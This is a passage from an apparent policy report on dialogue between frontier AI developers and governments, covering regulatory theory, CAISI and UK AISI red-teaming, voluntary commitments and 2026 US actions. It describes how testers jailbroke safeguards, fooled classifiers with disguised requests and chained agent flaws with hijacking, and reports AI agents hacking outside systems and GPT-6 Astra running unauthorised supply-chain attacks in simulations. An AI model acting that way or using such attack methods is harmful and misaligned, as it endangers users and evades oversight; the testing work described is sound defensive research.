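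A generous safe harbour may also make companies less careful, because they can expect forgiveness. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) limits the protection to companies that find a violation through systematic auditing, disclose it promptly and correct it, with exceptions for some serious or bad-faith cases. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that incident reporting may work better alongside safe harbours, or for risks that companies already want to report.

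Early access for defenders doesn't remove the case for liability either. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, finds that a longer period in which attackers lack access to a system justifies at least as much liability as a shorter one, because the stronger incentives can take effect while attackers are still shut out.

### Persuasion with sanctions behind it

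*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) proposes that regulators combine persuasion with sanctions, arranged as a pyramid. Regulators start at the base by talking to the company and appealing to its sense of responsibility. If that fails, they move up to tougher measures, and they can relent if the company starts to cooperate. For a frontier developer, the steps might run from a request for another test, through a formal warning and a fine, to an order suspending a release.

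Braithwaite writes in *Responsive regulation*, an online summary of the theory, that companies cooperate at the bottom of the regulatory pyramid because regulators have shown that they can escalate. In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, he calls such agencies "Benign Big Guns", which can use a soft approach because they have severe sanctions available. They also need a range of milder ones. When the American government used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026, it had a very severe sanction but no published series of milder steps below it.

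The pyramid partly supports the case for dialogue, because it combines persuasion with enforcement, and most contact between regulators and companies takes place at its base, where regulators rely on persuasion. It has two weaknesses when applied to AI. A regulator can escalate only after noticing that persuasion has failed, which requires information that a secretive developer withholds. Starting gently and learning from experience is also a poor plan if the first failure could be an epidemic. Ayres and Braithwaite would also give public interest groups a role in the regulatory process, but confidential talks leave little room for them.

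### Voluntary promises with penalties

The formal argument most favourable to voluntary commitments comes from a simulated race in Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Two developers compete for a large prize. Each can take safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skip them and risk a disaster that wipes out its gains. Developers across the population imitate the more successful strategies.

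When careless work is 1.5 times as fast, developers choose caution on their own if the chance of disaster is above about 78%. Below about 33%, they earn more by skipping precautions, both individually and as a group. Between those levels, they would all be better off if everyone were careful, but competition pushes each of them to cut corners. A regulator that could measure the danger would intervene only in that middle range. A regulator that can't measure it and punishes every shortcut also discourages useful work when the danger is low.

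Han and colleagues let the developers choose whether to sign a mutual safety agreement. If both sign and one breaks the agreement, its rival or an outside institution penalizes it by slowing it down. A developer that refuses to sign can take risks openly without punishment, but a rival that was willing to sign then stops taking precautions too. In the simulations, this arrangement usually produced more caution in the middle range than punishment alone, without suppressing fast work when the danger was low. If punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers signed and then broke the agreement.

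Unlike the public promises that AI companies have usually made, these agreements carry a penalty for breaking them, so they are closer to contracts or to a statute that companies may opt into. The simulation also assumes that everyone can see who broke the agreement, which leaves out the difficulty that Dye described. And it counts only the developers' own losses from a disaster. If it included people who might die in an epidemic, skipping precautions would look worse for society, and there would be less reason to let developers decline to sign. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) acknowledges that this line of research also simplifies by treating developers as either entirely safe or entirely unsafe.

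Later research has not settled how much auditing such promises would need. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists enforcing voluntary safety commitments as one question its simulation could address, but it works through other cases.

### Rules that companies can game

Compulsory rules also have formal problems. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) consider a regulator that sees only a system's test results. The regulator charges developers a fee to enter the market, which they earn back only if the results are good enough. A developer that privately expects to fail stays away, and so reveals what it knows without saying anything. Singh and colleagues prove that a rule can sort developers perfectly in this way only if no mixture of failing systems counts as a pass.

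Ordinary checklists often break that condition. Suppose a law requires a system to refuse at least 70% of dangerous cyber requests and 70% of dangerous biological ones. One version refuses all the cyber requests but only half the biological ones, and another does the reverse, so both fail. A developer that sends each request to one of the two at random refuses 75% of each kind and passes, although it has improved neither version. The regulator can tighten the rule to prevent this, but the tighter rule will reject some systems that meet the original standard. Singh and colleagues tested their method on fairness and on misleading patterns in data, not on weapons, so its use for catastrophic risks is still theoretical.

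A badly aimed rule may even do harm. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), one company builds a general-purpose AI system and another adapts it for a particular use. A weak minimum standard that applies only to the second company can leave the final product less safe than no standard would. Inspections also leave room for manipulation. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares AI companies with banks that game their stress tests, and treats when to inspect and what to look for as open questions for economists.

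### What repetition, reputation and testing change

Real developers and officials meet many times, and a developer may be penalized for lying about sufficiently serious matters. Both facts bring a developer's unproven claims closer to proof. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats talk and proof as ends of a continuum, with cases in between where a company can lie but suffers some consequence for it. A law against false statements to officials would therefore make voluntary briefings more informative.

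A meeting followed by a further message nearly always conveys more than the best single message, according to a result by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan that *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes. The expert doesn't know whether the meeting will lead to a second exchange and, disliking that uncertainty, reveals more at the start. An intermediary, such as the private body that Ball proposed, can also help, but how much depends on b. The best intermediary leaves a variance of b(1 − b)/3. At b = 0.1 that is 0.030, barely better than the 0.031 from direct talk. At b = 0.25, where direct talk conveys nothing, the best intermediary reduces the variance from 0.083 to 0.063.

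*Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (Kivinen and Kuzmics, 2025) shows why, even in a long relationship, officials can make only a weak threat to stop listening to a developer they catch lying. Once they have caught the lie, they still need the developer's information, and both sides would rather make up than stop talking. In the arrangements that survive this temptation, the expert tells the truth and the decision-maker uses it less fully than it would like. A government that depends on developers' goodwill might therefore go easy on them without any corruption or sympathy for the industry. From outside, this would be hard to distinguish from regulatory capture, in which a regulator drifts towards serving the companies it oversees.

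Kivinen and Kuzmics also assume that the truth becomes known after each round. That is reasonable for a forecast of next month's cyberattacks, but much less so for a claim that an AI system could not help someone start an epidemic, which might stay untested for years. The same delay weakens the effect of reputation, and in several older economic models they review, an expert's concern for reputation itself prevents full honesty.

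Government testing helps more directly because officials no longer rely on one informed party. If b is again 0.1 and tests narrow the possible risk to a range 0.4 wide, the remaining variance is 0.013, less than half of what talk alone would leave. The developer's unverified word then adds nothing, because the gap between the two sides is too large relative to the uncertainty that remains. This assumes that the testers examine the same system the company intends to release and have enough time and access to find what the company's own staff have found.

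## What has joint testing by developers and governments found and fixed?

Government testers have found serious weaknesses in products from OpenAI and Anthropic, and in the best-documented case OpenAI fixed what they found within one working day. This is the strongest direct evidence for dialogue, because the companies gave the testers access voluntarily. But most of the evidence comes from the companies and agencies involved, and it supports expert testing more than it supports keeping that testing voluntary.

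### How a CAISI agreement works

CAISI announced its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to its major new models before and after release. In return, the institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

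NIST (2026) gave more detail on the terms in slides for an advisory committee. CAISI shares its results with the developer in confidence so the developer can strengthen its safeguards. The developer waives its terms of service, which would otherwise forbid testers from trying to jailbreak the model, or get around those safeguards.

CAISI's staff and specialists from other agencies test a model's cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, often with its safeguards reduced. They work in a classified setting if the tests draw on secret information. They report their findings to the developer, and CAISI can test the model again after its public release. CAISI has also built a program that automatically searches for attacks and keeps improving the promising ones, which lets it compare how much effort it takes to break different models. NIST warns that standard security tests often overstate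 how well models resist an attacker who adapts.

By May 2026, CAISI had renegotiated both agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson calling the two partnerships "ongoing". New agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI brought the number of participating developers to five. In 2024, NIST presented the work as research into safety risks and ways to reduce them, but in 2026 it also wanted the government to understand "the state of international AI competition". The administration did not disclose the detailed terms, so outsiders can't tell whether the developers' obligations had changed.

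In May 2026, NIST counted more than 40 evaluations, including tests after release, but it did not say how many led a developer to change anything.

### Testers from other agencies

The US AI Safety Institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce in November 2024 to bring in experts on subjects that AI specialists may know little about, such as nuclear weapons and infectious disease. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the other founding members as the National Institutes of Health and the Departments of Energy (including ten national laboratories), Defense (including the NSA and a digital and AI office), and Homeland Security (including CISA).

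The members were to contribute experts and equipment, develop new tests together, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. The subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

CAISI still chairs the task force, which by May 2026 had participants from more than 10 agencies. According to NIST's slides, one of its goals is to pass findings to other national security offices that can use them. In a case like the hypothetical attack on water pumps, CISA might then learn of the danger from CAISI without waiting for the developer to call. But neither the slides nor the 2024 announcement describes a danger that TRAINS identified or a warning that one of its members acted on. The task force's growth is evidence of little beyond agencies' interest in taking part.

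### What the 2025 tests found

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the most detailed case, which concerns ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites and software on a person's behalf. OpenAI gave CAISI's team early access to learn how the system worked, and the team later attacked the released version.

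CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's agent. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could use in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. The testers first thought that OpenAI's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker, but when they combined the flaws with a method of hijacking AI agents, the complete attack worked about half the time. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

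Testers looking only for ordinary software flaws might have dismissed these two as harmless, since the attack also required knowledge of how AI agents go wrong. The case is therefore good evidence that government specialists can find flaws a developer has missed, but weaker evidence for pre-deployment testing, because customers were already using the product when CAISI found them. OpenAI mentions no real attack that exploited the flaws.

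In May 2025, testers from the British institute started attacking the safeguards that stop people from using OpenAI's products to make biological weapons. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which work against many different harmful requests. Whenever they found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the testers tried again. The work continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and the two organizations met about once a week.

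The testers produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product or how it enforced its policies, and others led it to retrain its classifiers, the automated filters that detect harmful content. OpenAI also closed gaps that could let such content through unchecked. It does not say how many reports led to a fix, or how long each fix took. According to OpenAI, the British institute concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Late in the testing, anyone developing a universal jailbreak would have triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned them.

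Anthropic worked with both institutes to test its classifiers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of several versions, before and after release, on models that included Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers fooled the classifiers with misleading text and by disguising harmful requests. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses individually. One universal jailbreak revealed a deeper problem, so the company redesigned the safeguards to address that whole class of attack. Anthropic was still using another jailbreak, produced by an automated system, to improve the safeguards when it wrote its account. The account gives no success rates for the attacks or dates for the repairs, so it is harder to assess than OpenAI's description of the two agent flaws.

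Both companies attribute much of the success to how much they let the testers see.

| What the testers received | How it helped them | Who describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Models without safeguards | They could measure what the model was able to do and develop attacks before facing the defences | Both companies |
| Prototypes of new safeguards | They could find weaknesses before the safeguards went into use | Both companies |
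| Internal policies and design details | They could concentrate on likely weak points | Both companies |
| Scores from the filters | They could see how close an attack had come to working | Anthropic |
| The reasoning of the AI monitors | They could see why a monitor had missed something | OpenAI |
| The option to switch off single defences | They could test each layer separately | OpenAI |
| A pause on account bans | They could carry on after the system had detected them | OpenAI |

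Real attackers have almost none of this. OpenAI points out that some of the failures would have been much harder for attackers to find, so the number of flaws is a poor measure of the danger to the public.

The depth of access is also the part of this record that most favours voluntary work. A statute can require a developer to hand over a model, but it would be harder to write one that made the developer's engineers meet the testers every week and build new test versions in response to their results, as OpenAI's did. A reluctant company could probably comply with an order while helping much less. Nobody has compared voluntary and compulsory testing, so the size of the difference is unknown.

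The two institutes confirmed the companies' accounts without adding much to them. NIST credited CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements" and referred readers to the companies' posts for details. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, by the British institute, AISI, did the same. The institutes would presumably have objected to a false description of their own work. But the companies chose which findings to describe, and a year into the partnership they had good reason to make it look worthwhile.

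### A filter for nuclear questions

Officials can also help a developer build a safeguard. In April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that maintains the American nuclear arsenal, began testing whether Anthropic's Claude models would reveal dangerous nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the tests took place in a top secret environment, and that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in one.

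After a year of this, the NNSA and Anthropic began work on a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Neither could share everything with the other, because much of what the NNSA knew was classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. The NNSA therefore wrote a list of warning signs that it could legally share, and Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. To test it, Anthropic generated artificial prompts from the NNSA's examples. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled the prompts correctly, and Anthropic used the feedback to improve the system.

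In a preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the test prompts were dangerous. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300, which would leave roughly 80 harmless prompts. Wrongly flagging none of 80 is encouraging, but a classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations would still have about a 9% chance of the same result.

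Small error rates matter here because hardly anyone who asks Claude about nuclear physics wants to build a bomb. If the classifier examined 10,000 harmless conversations and 10 dangerous ones, an error rate of 1% would produce 100 false alarms and only nine or ten correct alarms. Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on a share of real conversations. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some people who were only discussing the news. A second system, which reviews groups of flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic published no error rates for real use.

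No company could have written the NNSA's list alone, so confidential cooperation seems almost essential for this kind of safeguard. Using the safeguard is still optional. Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could adopt something similar "if they choose".

### A harder test in late 2026

The AI Security Institute measures hacking skill on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon completed such an attack too, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

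The institute then built a much harder range, called Zero Energy. Unlike the institute's earlier ranges, it contained no deliberate weakness for the model to find. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the work took five months, that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the network, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The institute tested three OpenAI models on the range.

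| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two Astra models worked without human help. They formed theories about the network, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do on its ranges before. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

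The test conditions favoured the models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what the public could do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company's defenders might have noticed an intruder within 15 hours. Even so, the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors is very large, and officials have now measured it themselves.

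The result also let officials check OpenAI's assessment. OpenAI classes a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. The company wrote that definition and decides which models meet it. It gave GPT-6.2 Astra the rating at launch, and the institute said its results supported the rating for both Astra models. This corroboration is useful, though a developer's warning about its own product was already fairly believable.

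OpenAI had acted on the danger before this test of GPT-6.2 Astra. While it was preparing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said its preliminary evaluations could not rule out the Critical level. It isolated the model more strictly, encrypted the stored copies, monitored everything the model did, and required an alignment evaluation before its own staff could use it. It also trained the model to resist jailbreaks. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Zero Energy runs could not test this refusal rate because the safeguards were off. Public safety depends heavily on that rate because the capability the safeguards restrict is now so strong.

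The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released it on 17 November. The institute published its results on 1 December, and the NCSC urged organisations to reassess their defences. Officials therefore had the results a few days before the release, but most of the organisations that might need them had to wait until two weeks after it.

UK AISI also studies what models do without permission. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes tests that placed the model in simulated software projects. In 29.2% of the simulations, it carried out unauthorised attacks, such as creating false identities and adding malicious code. It touched no real systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, has sections on UK AISI's evaluations, so a voluntary test can lead to public disclosure when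 the developer agrees.

### Would the developers have found the problems anyway?

The 2025 accounts show that officials found flaws and that companies fixed many of them, but nobody has the evidence to say how much danger the partnership removed. OpenAI's biological safeguards also went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing, some of it by outside partners, and those testers might have found the same flaws a few weeks later. Measuring the partnership's effect would require something like giving government testers one version of a safeguard, leaving a similar version to the company's own staff, and then having a third team attack both.

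Private testers can get similar results. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and sent OpenAI its first findings four days later. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening when OpenAI's separate filters were off. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request in the test. The versions with full safeguards had refused them throughout, so the update fixed a backup defence. It is still one of the clearest examples of a fix before release, with dates and a second test to confirm it, and it did not need a government tester. The case for government testers is stronger where the test requires classified knowledge, as the nuclear classifier did.

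The failures are harder to count than the successes. CAISI's 40 evaluations and the AI Security Institute's research on more than 30 frontier systems must have produced many unpublished findings. Some may be too dangerous to describe. Others may concern weaknesses that a developer judged too expensive to fix, and a tester bound by confidentiality could not easily complain about those in public. A researcher who relied on the published cases would conclude that developers nearly always respond well, and could not find out otherwise.

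Even when a test result is very alarming, the company decides whether to release the model. In September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short on safety (Young, 2026, *OpenAI pulls GPT-6.1 Astra release after model falls short on safety*). Two months later, it released GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards, after rating the model's cyber capability as Critical. The British institute had no power to order the first decision or prevent the second, though both may have been right.

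## Have companies and governments kept their word under voluntary arrangements?

OpenAI could have released GPT-6.2 Astra whatever the British testers told it, so anyone relying on dialogue had to trust the company to keep its promises. Developers have to trust officials too, because officials who learn what a model can do may decide to restrict it. Since 2023, companies have published good evidence that they kept some promises but little that they kept others, especially the promise to share information with governments. The American government has technically kept its June 2026 promise not to license AI models, but ten days after making it, officials used a different power against Anthropic, which then shut down two of its models.

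### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to let outsiders test their models, to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept these promises.

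*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. For each of the 16 companies, two researchers separately looked for evidence that the company itself had published by 31 December 2024, and the whole team settled their disagreements. The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3% (25 points out of 30). Apple scored lowest, at 13.3% (four points), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the first six places.

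| Promise | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Join a forum for sharing information | 100% | All 16 belonged to a NIST consortium |
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92.2% | Half the companies made no models of this kind and scored anyway |
| Share information with other companies | 56.3% | Nine companies scored |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34.4% | Eight companies scored zero |
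| Protect model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |
| Share information with governments | 12.5% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored |

The paper's results section gives 22.9% for model weight security, but the company scores it lists are consistent with the 17% in its abstract. Every company earned points for reporting what its models could do, which also helps to sell the models.

The bottom row is the most relevant to dialogue. All 16 companies had joined a body for sharing information, but only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, had an arrangement under which officials received non-public information. Both signed their agreements in 2024 with the institute that became CAISI. Wang and colleagues did not count sales to the government, executives' testimony to Congress or answers to investigators.

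Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company that scored zero may have kept its promise without publishing evidence. This is quite likely for weight security, since a detailed account of a company's defences could help a thief. In 2024, a journalist at MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done. Six replied, and their answers also showed less progress on sharing information than on red-teaming, so the low score probably isn't just due to the scoring method.

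Other features of the study made companies look better than they were. A company that produced no audio or images could earn up to four points, or 13 percentage points, for labelling them. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company did something else that undermined it. The two scorers initially disagreed on nearly a quarter of their 480 judgements, largely because the commitments were vague.

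The scores do not show whether the promises changed anyone's behaviour. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0% and the next eight 44.6%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices already matched the commitments better, which could have raised its scores without any change in behaviour.

Sharing with the government has improved since the study's cut-off. Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026, so four of the 16 companies would now earn the point that only two earned then, doubling the score to 25%. xAI, which never made the 2023 commitments, also signed an agreement. OpenAI provided some newer evidence on weight security in 2026, when it disclosed that it had encrypted the stored copies of GPT-6 Astra. California has turned part of the promise to publish safety information into a legal duty.

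A company can also withdraw a promise. Anthropic's safety framework once committed it to pause training if a model's capabilities got ahead of the company's safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

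This is a serious argument, and it describes the same trap as Han and colleagues' simulated race. It is also a reason not to rely on unilateral promises. Anthropic changed its policy openly and deceived no one. But officials who had counted on the pause could not prevent its removal, which came just as models were becoming dangerous enough for a pause to matter.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

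The next set of White House promises followed a summer in which AI agents from several developers broke into other companies' systems. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Microsoft and Amazon, which had made the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

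Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the text, which sets out four layers of control. First, a company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and after release. This covers cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and models that break into computer systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that problems get fixed. Third, the company brings in "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to check the controls again. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved.

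The reports therefore go to the company's own directors, and none of the four layers sends them to the government or the public. On paper, at least, the accord provides for less dialogue than the 2023 commitments did. It also sets no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. The signatories acknowledged that it might later make sense to turn the four steps into law.

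Supporters disagreed about how much the accord had achieved. David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes him as treating the job as finished. Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it only a start. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026), from the Cato Institute, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" but says it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, liked its balance between regulation and the freedom to innovate, and pointed out that developers also need that freedom to invent better safety methods.

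Critics objected to the accord's vague wording and to self-policing itself. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps in it or had promised them before. They quoted Robin Jia, a computer scientist who worried that the leading developers' intentions might not match the public interest. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risk.

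Events that week gave both sides some support. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team of the kind the accord calls for is not much use if executives can ignore it. But the day before the signing, OpenAI had halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, though no law required it to. The accord's main additions are the outside auditor and the board committee, which might make warnings harder to ignore.

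In early October, Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to oversee the companies' work. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that its leaders would be the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, which might give a broken public promise some legal consequence. The task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*.

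The September text had no deadlines, but task force officials met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on some. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes softer wording on the board committees, which the companies "will aim" to convene by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

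These dates make the accord easier to check than its predecessor. Outsiders will soon be able to see which companies have named an auditor and announced a timetable, but they won't learn what the auditors find unless a company chooses to publish it. The order of the deadlines is odd, because auditors could start a month before companies must have any standards for them to audit.

### What the government promised, and what it did

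In May 2026, the Trump administration invited the heads of five AI companies to the Oval Office to watch the president sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that a few last-minute calls were enough to stop the signing, even though that version of the order already disclaimed any mandatory authority over developers.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA, CISA and other agencies 60 days to create a classified method of measuring a model's hacking ability and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. By the same deadline, they had to design a voluntary framework with developers. It would let a developer ask whether a model still in development met the threshold, give the government access to the model, and help officials choose the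 trusted partners who would receive it first.

The White House text promises to protect developers' secrets and intellectual property during this access and to limit how officials may use the model. The same section disclaims licensing. A later clause, standard in such orders, prevents anyone from enforcing these promises in court. If an official leaked a developer's secrets, the company would have to find another law to sue under.

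Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, rather than before its release to the public. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners may have a model to themselves, so a model could stay with them indefinitely if the developer agreed.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Did the law compel the company? |
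|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the order and disclaims licensing | No |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department puts export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models | Yes |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request | No |
| 1 July | Anthropic's models return after the department lifts the controls | The compulsion ends |
| 8 July | The administration clears GPT-5.6 for general release | No |
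| 3–4 August | Officials finish the framework and discuss it with selected companies | No |
| November | The administration still refuses to publish the framework | No |

Officials kept some of their commitments. The 60-day period ended on Saturday, 1 August, and a White House official announced the following Monday that the tests were ready. GPT-5.6's wider release came after a 12-day wait, well under the 30 days the order allows. The Commerce Department did not rely on Section 3 when it acted against Anthropic, so the disclaimer of licensing remained literally true.

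Anthropic has the strongest complaint. If officials did give it the assurances it describes, they reversed themselves within days.

OpenAI's treatment was milder but also hard to reconcile with a settled voluntary process. Officials asked it to hold back GPT-5.6 more than five weeks before they finished the framework, so nobody could have told the company what standard the model had to meet. OpenAI was polite about the request in its announcement and told officials which partners would use the model. Altman was blunter on social media, calling the limited launch "bad news" and writing that the company had been planning to open access to everyone.

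### Was this licensing under another name?

The Center for American Progress argues that the administration's steps together amounted to a licensing system, though it accepts that no single step created one. The administration had decided what standard a model must meet, who could use it early and when it could be released to the public. On the other side of politics, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours free markets, reached much the same view, describing a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

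A defender of the administration could reply that emergency powers and dialogue are separate. Export controls rest on their own laws, with civil and criminal penalties, and existed long before the June order. Trump disclaimed licensing under one section of that order and did not promise to give up his other powers. A government that talks to developers about dangerous models presumably needs some way to act if talking fails. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

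The legal part of this reply seems right. Just Security goes further, arguing that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system by executive order, because courts would immediately have blocked one without a statute behind it. The word "licensing" also fits Anthropic's case poorly. Anthropic released its models and then had to withdraw them, which is closer to a product recall than to a refused application.

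The release of GPT-5.6 looks much more like licensing. OpenAI had a finished product it wanted to sell, and it waited until officials agreed before releasing it. It could legally have refused, but the government had just taken a rival's best models off the market, which made its request harder to turn down.

The separation is also weak in practice. The Commerce Department houses CAISI and also holds the export-control power that stopped Fable and Mythos. LawAI warned Germany about this problem. Nothing in the public record shows that CAISI's findings led to the export controls, but a developer deciding what to show CAISI can't rule it out, and its lawyers will probably assume they did.

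Anthropic had another reason to suspect the government's motives. Since February, the Defense Department had been fighting the company over a contract for AI services on classified systems, and the administration was in court trying to designate it a "supply chain risk". The export controls may have been unrelated to that dispute, but the government had published no standard for judging the models, so outsiders could not tell whether it was responding to a danger or to the dispute.

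The term "licensing" is about half right. In June and July, developers faced something like the restrictions of a licensing system, but without the published criteria, deadline and right of appeal that normally come with a licence. The public also had no assurance that officials would apply the same restrictions to the next dangerous model.

### Who loses when the rules are secret

The August framework might have fixed this, but the administration decided not to publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that only the companies invited to take part would know the details. A White House official told Reuters that the tests were ready but did not explain how the government would measure models or report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

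Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the August meeting or heard about it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, gives the fullest account. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but her source said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. A mixed group of officials, rather than one agency, then reviews it in a secure setting that logs everyone's access. The company's own staff may have only limited use of the model during the review.

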